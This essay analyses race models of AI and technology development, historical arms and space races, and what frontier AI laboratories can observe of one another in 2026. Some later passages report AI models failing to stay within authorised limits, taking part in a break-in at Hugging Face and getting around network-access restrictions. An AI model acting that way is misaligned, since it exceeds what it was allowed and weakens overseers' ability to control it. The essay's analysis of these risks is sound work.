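If everyone's capability is public, the more capable team, the leader, always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ. To match a leader with safety *s*, the follower would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also what it could expect from winning. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure as long as the follower doesn't prefer to win, so it can choose

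*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster.

| Enmity | Range | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

Making capabilities public doubles the risk in the first race. When they are private, the winner takes risks only if both teams' capabilities are below 2, which happens in 44 per cent of races. When they are public, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens in 56 per cent of races, and its risks are larger on average.

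In the second race, a disaster is less likely when capabilities are public. When they are private, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only two thirds, because cutting corners matters so much in this race. When they are public, a leader that sees it is at least half a point ahead takes no risk, and this happens in a quarter of races.

For two teams and a range of at least 1 + *e*, the risk is (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) with private capabilities and *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) with public ones. The two are equal when

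μ = [(1 + *e*)² + *e*²]/(3*e*)

At an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a range of 1.67. Publicity is safer below that range and more dangerous above it. The formula works only up to an enmity of about 0.62, because beyond that it gives a range smaller than 1 + *e*. Between there and 1, publicity still goes from safer to more dangerous as the range grows, but at a smaller range than the formula gives (about 1.44 for an enmity of 0.9). At an enmity of 1, publicity is never safer.

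A wide range of capabilities favours secrecy. When capabilities are private, a dangerous winner can emerge only if both teams are weak, and doubling the range makes this a quarter as likely. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from the two teams being close, and doubling the range only roughly halves that chance.

Adding teams can also raise or lower the risk, depending on whether capabilities are public. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12 to 27 per cent when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. When capabilities are private, the risk falls from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

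In this model, teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that do. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state when they wrote, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. But a team learns about its own ability as it works, so this ignorance doesn't last long. In practice, the choice is usually between each team knowing only its own capabilities and every team knowing everyone's.

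### When luck decides part of the race

A leader in this model always wins, however small its lead in score. Real research depends partly on luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add to the two-team race. If one team's score is *k* points higher, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* is decisiveness, a measure of how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 60 per cent chance at a decisiveness of 2, 77 per cent at 6 and 98 per cent at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

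Luck matters most when two teams know that they are level. If one lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and each extra win is worth *es*. Setting the gain equal to the cost of ε/2 gives

*s* = 2/(*me*)

With an enmity of 0.9, equally capable teams are completely safe up to a decisiveness of about 2.2, but they would take no precautions if luck played no part. The next table, calculated from the model's equations, shows the risk of disaster for different leads in capability when both teams know the gap and enmity is the same.

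| Leader's advantage | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 6 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 points | 5% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 point | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes close races safer because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. It makes very uneven races slightly more dangerous, because the follower sometimes wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a follower one point behind chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and wins about 15 per cent of the time.

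Publishing capabilities lowers the risk when rivals learn that they are far apart and raises it when they learn that they are close, provided the race is fairly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, in which public capabilities are safer than private ones below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. When capabilities are public, most of the risk comes from close races, and close races become safer fastest as luck starts to matter.

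Even in that case, secrecy is safer only in races that are quite decisive but still depend partly on luck. When luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of almost exactly 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a formula for when public capabilities become more dangerous than private ones in a race without luck, but they print (1 + *e*)³ where the risk formulas give (1 + *e*)². The cube must be a mistake. With it, public capabilities would become more dangerous only above a range of 2.42 at an enmity of 0.5, but at a range of 2 the risk is already 22.9 per cent with public capabilities and 18.8 per cent with private ones.

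In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too, for instance because both sides test dangerous prototypes. Each team then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so the risk rises whatever the teams know. In the plotted case, with no luck and neither team knowing any capabilities, the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent when both teams' precautions matter equally.

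The first atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It sharply increased its spending and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the test.

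This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose along with decisiveness. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. If fear of a rival had been the main reason for those risks, the news that Germany was losing should have reduced them.

### Four historical cases

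Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to four cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap.

| Case | Information | Gap with the leader | Risk according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile claims | Private | Large | High |
| Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's bomb | Private | Small | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

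The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have given up the race if the Soviet Union had proved its claims.

The dates fit this account badly. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, an article from the period, traced the acceleration of American missile work to 1953, when scientists worked out how to fit a nuclear warhead into a small package. According to *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile*, the United States first tested its Atlas missile in mid-1957, before Khrushchev's boast, though the test failed. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' own figures, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had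 only 4, but more than 1,000 by 1965. It may have ordered some of these earlier, but most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

It is also unclear who in the United States believed the claims. In early 1959, the head of the CIA's missile branch asked specialists in foreign broadcasts to analyse what Moscow was saying about its rockets, according to a history by the agency (CIA, 1975). According to American Heritage, President Eisenhower privately knew that the United States was ahead. Day adds in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty. The model treats a country as a single player with one belief, but here the president, the Air Force and the public seem to have believed different things.

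The number of missiles is also a poor measure of precautions. Accidents would be a more direct sign of lost safety. In October 1960 a Soviet rocket exploded and killed the commander of the country's missile forces and dozens of others, as Khrushchev recalled in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*. One accident can't establish that haste was the cause, though it might suggest that the weaker side was cutting corners. The explosion also harmed only the country that took the risk, whereas a disaster in the model harms both.

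RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) notes that the Soviet Union used the same type of rocket for its successful missile test in August 1957 and for launching Sputnik, the first satellite, several weeks later. Emery-Xu and colleagues thus count one rivalry in the same year as two cases, a missile race with a large hidden gap and a space race with a small visible one. They are right that the United States hurried after Sputnik. An attempt in December failed, but it launched its own satellite within four months of Sputnik. But they concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races, so it is weak evidence that close public races lead to disaster.

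South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret, completing the first in 1979. Its programme did not set off a race with its rivals, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to this secrecy. They call the first weapon thermonuclear, which is almost certainly wrong, since South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons. It is also unclear why they describe the gap between South Africa and its rivals as small, since the superpowers had thousands of far more advanced weapons and South Africa's neighbours had none.

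The case also doesn't match the model very well. When capabilities are private, a team's safety depends on its own capability, not on a gap it can't see. At an enmity of 1 and with no luck, teams with capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4 would be completely safe, while teams with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would be very dangerous, although the gap is the same. So the model doesn't predict that a small hidden gap is generally safe.

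Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that, in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries far behind the nuclear powers know that racing would be futile. They cite Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical capability to build weapons but chose not to. However, the paper also notes that members receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and that countries seeking weapons risk retaliation. Either could explain restraint even if countries didn't know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to build weapons anyway to its high enmity. Without a separate measure of enmity, that could explain almost any exception.

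One case in each category is too few to separate the effect of information from other differences, such as the technology, the number of countries and the penalties for being caught. The cases show that rivals care about what they can see of each other, but they don't show that publicity raises or lowers the risk of a disaster in the way the model predicts. In their summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

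### When rivals can respond to each other

Both models leave out much of what made information important in the earlier races. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't become more careful after taking a lead or less careful after losing one. Its capability is fixed before the race, so it can't respond to discouraging news by spending less on research. Decisiveness is also fixed, although the atomic bomb example suggests that it rises as a project nears completion. Teams also can't choose to reveal or hide anything, even though a team with a large lead might want to prove that lead to scare off its rival.

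Modeling a race over time can change the results substantially. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between rivals makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high and safer when it is low. If that is right, learning that rivals are far apart isn't always reassuring.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster continues while either firm is still developing. In one of their examples, the hazard rate of disaster during development is 1 per year, and firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If both firms stop immediately, each can expect 10 times its current yearly profit, compared with about 1.2 times if both race forever and about 0.7 times for a firm that stops alone and whose rival never notices. A firm that stops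 therefore needs its rival to notice and stop too. If noticing takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, but if it takes less, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

A small improvement in transparency can also do harm if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. Suppose each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 per cent. If detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both can agree to stop on the same day, because secretly continuing until the rival's stop is confirmed would be too dangerous. If detection is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails and both race until disaster. Stopping first and relying on a willing rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven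 months.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can occur. Hiding new capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

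Openness therefore reduces danger here because a rival can respond to what it sees, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden capabilities cause no risk until a firm deploys them. If a system can cause a disaster while still inside the laboratory, secrecy has a further drawback that this version doesn't include.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two countries either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Racing is most likely when the countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead and fears a disaster, it may pause while the other races to catch up. Both pause if they think a disaster would be bad enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a worse disaster is equivalent to lower enmity,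 since only the relative value of the outcomes matters. If losing the race is worth nothing and a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good, enmity is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper treats the gap between the countries as known, so it doesn't compare openness with secrecy.

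More competitors may also make restraint harder. *Racing to the Precipice* found this when capabilities are public, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a race game. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if that player won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than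 60, but found no significant difference.

Later choices depended more on what the other player did. In an analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A lead didn't seem to make players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice themselves.

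Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the comparisons need repeating. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the theory centres on a danger that all players share. All the players could see their opponents' choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been safer without that information.

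## What frontier AI laboratories can see of one another

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic, which makes Claude, can try each other's products as soon as they go on sale, but not the models that the other uses only internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Rivals learn about such models mainly from what the companies publish, from journalists and from accidents.

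### From training run to release

A model can pass through four stages. During a training run, the company can test saved copies of the model. Once the run ends, staff can use the model for their own work, including research on its successor. The company may then offer it to selected outsiders, such as safety testers or a few customers. Some models never reach the last stage, general release, when anyone can use them, including rivals.

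Companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model. The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and gave the months when three unreleased models finished training, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The table lists these alongside some of OpenAI's models.

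| Model | What is known of its time inside the company | Outside access before release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Working by July 2025 | Three former olympiad winners graded its proofs | None when OpenAI announced the result |
| OpenAI's model for open mathematics problems | Solving them by September 2026 | Unknown | No date as of October 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests by September 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI postponed it |
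| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unknown | Unknown | From 17 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Finished training in July 2026 | METR saw internal data | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Finished in August or September 2026 | METR saw internal data | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Finished in September or October 2026 | METR saw internal data | None by 5 November 2026 |

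Anthropic had thus kept Model 2 to itself for at least three months after training ended. The interval for GPT-6.2 is unknown because the date its training ended isn't public, though its release date is. METR also listed an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily recent or advanced.

A release can also be late for reasons other than slow research. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later called the decision a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A rival that judged OpenAI only by its products that October would have underestimated its progress.

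Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that almost no rules governed such use. Mills's sources said the companies had since begun to debate whether to keep their most capable models for internal use permanently, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

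### How rivals learn, and how late

| Channel | What it reveals | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Product access | What a released model can do, and its price and speed | After the whole period of internal use |
| System cards, the safety documents that accompany a model | The company's own tests, and sometimes hints about its research | Usually at release |
| Benchmark results | Scores on shared tests | Usually at or after release |
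| Papers and research results | Methods, or examples of what a model can do | Weeks or months later, if ever |
| Staff moves | How a rival works, including what it tried without success | When someone changes employer |
| Press leaks | Plans, disputes and rough comparisons | Sometimes within days |
| Estimates of computing capacity | How large a training run a company could afford | Sometimes before the model exists |

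Product access gives rivals the most reliable information, since they can run whatever tests they like. But a company may get more out of a model than its customers do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure comes from a social media remark rather than a measurement, but it is plausible that companies use more computing power than their customers.

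Rivals also learn little about unreleased models from benchmarks. METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover only public models. If a company announces a score before release, rivals have to guess how well it describes the eventual product. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 performed worse than the preview version the foundation had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

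Staff moves are the hardest channel to study because nobody publishes a record of what researchers tell their new employers. A researcher who joins a rival can't easily forget which approaches failed, even if a contract forbids passing on documents. Anthropic's data for METR included records crediting progress to particular employees, which would be useful to a competitor deciding whom to hire.

Leaks arrive quickly but are imprecise. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, so one disgruntled employee probably did not invent the story. But some of them feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to stress how dangerous the models were. The sources also compared unreleased models with released ones from the same companies, so even if they were entirely right, a rival could not tell from this whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead.

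Accidents can reveal an internal model against its owner's wishes. Unreleased OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, another internal OpenAI model got around restrictions on its network access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in a safety document of 18 November that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Rivals therefore know that OpenAI lost about eleven days, but not how far its training runs had got.

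Computing capacity is easier to observe because data centres are large and expensive. An outsider can estimate a company's total supply of chips, but has to guess how the company divides it between training, experiments and customers. A rival that tracked only chips would also miss progress that came from better methods. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up since late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

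### Mathematics from an unreleased model

OpenAI's mathematics results are the clearest case of a company using an internal model's output to show what the model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month, it claimed that the model had solved more than 100 other open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not name the problems, and mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check.

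On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given a model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for individual problems.

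Outsiders could check at least part of the mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A Lean proof can confirm that a result follows from its assumptions, but experts still have to judge whether the result is new and answers the question mathematicians were asking.

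Outsiders can check a proof, but they can't tell from it how much help the model had, how many attempts it needed or what the work cost. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The list of 4,000 attempted problems also comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't work out a success rate independently.

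The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that OpenAI can produce research mathematics on a large scale, but weak evidence of how it does so. Even without knowing how, a rival laboratory that had doubted whether current methods could produce such results now has a reason to keep trying, like the followers in races where the goal may be impossible.

Rivals had even less information in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Independent graders marked the proofs, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's design or costs.

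Anthropic has made a similar demonstration. One of its mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof. Its correctness is therefore better established than that of most of OpenAI's manuscripts, but it is just as hard to judge how much of the work the model did and how much the mathematician did.

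### Claims about AI doing AI research

A laboratory's internal models matter to the race mainly because they can help build the next ones. Both companies published figures on this in September 2026, and outsiders could verify almost none of them.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices, and for the heaviest-using tenth the figure was above $7,000. Agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

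A rival can learn from these numbers how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but the numbers measure activity and spending, not discoveries. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual measures, because other bottlenecks remain.

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. This percentage can't be converted into OpenAI's agent-days, so the two announcements don't show which company has automated more of its research.

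METR's review is the closest thing to an independent check. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

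Anthropic had put this estimate at 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR explained that adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase is well within the margin of error. METR also cautioned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to score and may exaggerate progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

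Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap.

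This is the spillover problem from the disclosure models. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for methods but less convincing for simple facts about how fast a company is moving. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

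The public wording was consistent with that estimate, but also with a factor of 1.2. Anthropic could have published the number without explaining how it had achieved the acceleration. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

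METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report also relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including an internal survey of how staff used the models.

### OpenAI publishes its training figures

OpenAI went further than Anthropic on 22 November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He considered publication worthwhile because he wants laboratories to agree on limits that they would not cross until they can monitor their models better.

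The figures are log-perplexities. To calculate one, researchers give a model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 and 40 per cent, respectively. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to one that scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

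A rival can learn from this that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, which the company credits mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published curve also extends beyond GPT-6.2 to the next internal model, which scores better still. Few companies have published a measured gap between a product and its unreleased successor.

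But perplexity reflects only part of a model's development. OpenAI made little progress on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its products improved greatly. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, including those that taught models to reason through problems, so a rival tracking only perplexity would have missed it.

Rivals also can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own private code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and no other laboratory has published comparable scores. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently, so equally good models can get different scores. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's switch to a new way of dividing text after GPT-4 may distort the curve, and OpenAI admits that the sample was small.

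### Why the gap between products can mislead

Outsiders often measure a race by comparing released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. Such an estimate can be accurate for released models but wrong about how far apart the laboratories are, because it includes the time each developer waits before release.

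Suppose a leading laboratory reaches some level of capability internally, and an open-model developer reaches the same level later. Each then waits a while before releasing its model. The gap between the two releases equals the gap between the laboratories, plus the follower's wait, minus the leader's. Rearranging gives

internal gap = gap between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

If releases are four months apart, the internal gap is six months when the leader waits three months to release and the follower waits one, but only two months when those waits are reversed. These waits are invented, because nobody outside the company knows the actual ones for most models. Model 2 suggests that a wait of three months or more is realistic for a leading laboratory, though one model can't establish what is typical.

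The error grows if the leader starts to wait longer before releasing its models, so a laboratory that held back a dangerous model would make the race look closer than it was. If the leader stopped releasing its best models altogether, as some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, open models would eventually match the last one it had released. The measured gap would then shrink to nothing, even if the leader's internal models were improving faster than ever.

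A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much progress a laboratory makes in that time. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company now makes nearly as much progress in three months as it did in six before October 2025.

The distance between OpenAI and Anthropic is even less clear. Both have published evidence that their internal models are ahead of their released products, but OpenAI's evidence is a score on private code and Anthropic's is growth relative to its own past. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted METR report also contains perplexity scores for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. Even if it does, someone would have to test both companies' internal models on the same text to learn which is ahead in pretraining.

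## What the race models imply for AI laboratories and disclosure rules

Since outsiders can't tell which AI laboratory is ahead, the competition between them looks more like the models with private progress than those with public progress. But most of these models also assume two firms, one prize and a known finish line, and the AI industry differs on each point.

### How well the models fit

The competition effect is weaker for AI laboratories than in a patent race, because a laboratory that releases a comparable model a few months after its rival still finds customers, while the loser of a patent race gets nothing. Suppose that in Kocourek's public race, with the numbers used earlier, the first firm to finish still earns the full prize and the second earns half as much. Solving the equations again shows that a follower then cuts its effort by about 11 per cent when its rival passes the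 first stage, instead of 29 per cent. A leader still speeds up when its rival catches up, but by 28 per cent instead of 48. If the second firm earned as much as the first, neither would react to the other's progress.

The AI race also has no agreed finish line. The closest thing to one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The first laboratory to achieve this might pull permanently ahead, but nobody knows how soon that could happen. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build a successor without people but might soon be able to. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had claimed in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

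This mismatch means that Kocourek's exact thresholds for disclosure don't apply to AI laboratories, because he calculates them backwards from the finish line. The more general result, that a firm works harder when its next breakthrough would add more value, doesn't depend on a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's results on restraint don't depend on one either, since their firms continue developing a technology until they choose to stop.

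Kocourek also assumes that a leader can prove it has passed a stage. In AI, a computer-checked mathematical proof comes close to this, but a score on private data or a general claim to be ahead does not. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This may make their warnings more believable, but it doesn't cover ordinary boasts about capability.

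Disclosure in AI can also help rivals. Gill's model includes this spillover, so it is a better guide than Kocourek's. It predicts that a leader may publish modest results but hide its best ones, and this should hold in AI, at least for methods.

Announcing a lead is riskier when there are more than two competitors, because any rival that has secretly caught up would probably speed up. Suppose a leader thinks each rival has a 30 per cent chance of having caught up. With one rival, the chance that it is still behind is 70 per cent. With four rivals whose progress is independent, the chance that all of them are behind is only 24 per cent. Deterrence is therefore harder in a crowded race, although a small laboratory far from the frontier might still give up.

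### Do laboratories react to each other's progress?

There is little data on how laboratories change their research after a rival's announcement, so most of what follows is inference from the models and a few recent events.

One claim is that hidden progress keeps followers investing. Suppose a follower has judged the leading laboratory by its products, then learns that the leader is much further ahead than those products indicated. If the follower then orders less computing power, reduces hiring or moves to a narrower market, that would suggest secrecy had kept it in the race.

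Secrecy can also discourage a follower that overestimates what its rivals are hiding. Laboratories already know that their competitors have unreleased models, so they are unlikely to assume that a rival's products are its best work. They also commit to data centres well in advance, so they can't easily adjust spending in response to each piece of news. If a follower kept investing, or invested more, after a hidden lead came to light, the claim that learning of a rival's lead discourages followers would look weaker.

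Google's behaviour is weak evidence against the claim. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both published striking figures about their internal progress. Google had clearly not given up, but it had probably begun training at least some of these models before it could have reacted to those figures. The dates when companies commit to new training runs would be much better evidence than release dates, but companies rarely publish them.

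Another claim is that announcing a lead deters rivals. Kocourek's model supports this for difficult research, and Glaeser and Landsman's evidence on patents is consistent with it. If announcements deter rivals in AI, we would expect a rival to cancel a planned model or leave part of the market soon after one, with no setback of its own to explain the decision.

The best-known slowdowns of autumn 2026 don't fit that description. OpenAI paused after an incident with one of its own models. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It said that no incident had caused the training delay and that the extra time would let it improve security and alignment. A company might not admit to being discouraged, but Anthropic also called for laws to slow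 the whole industry when it announced the delay, which would be odd for a discouraged follower.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, deterrence is unlikely to work among them, since each has a realistic chance of catching up. It could still work against companies much further behind.

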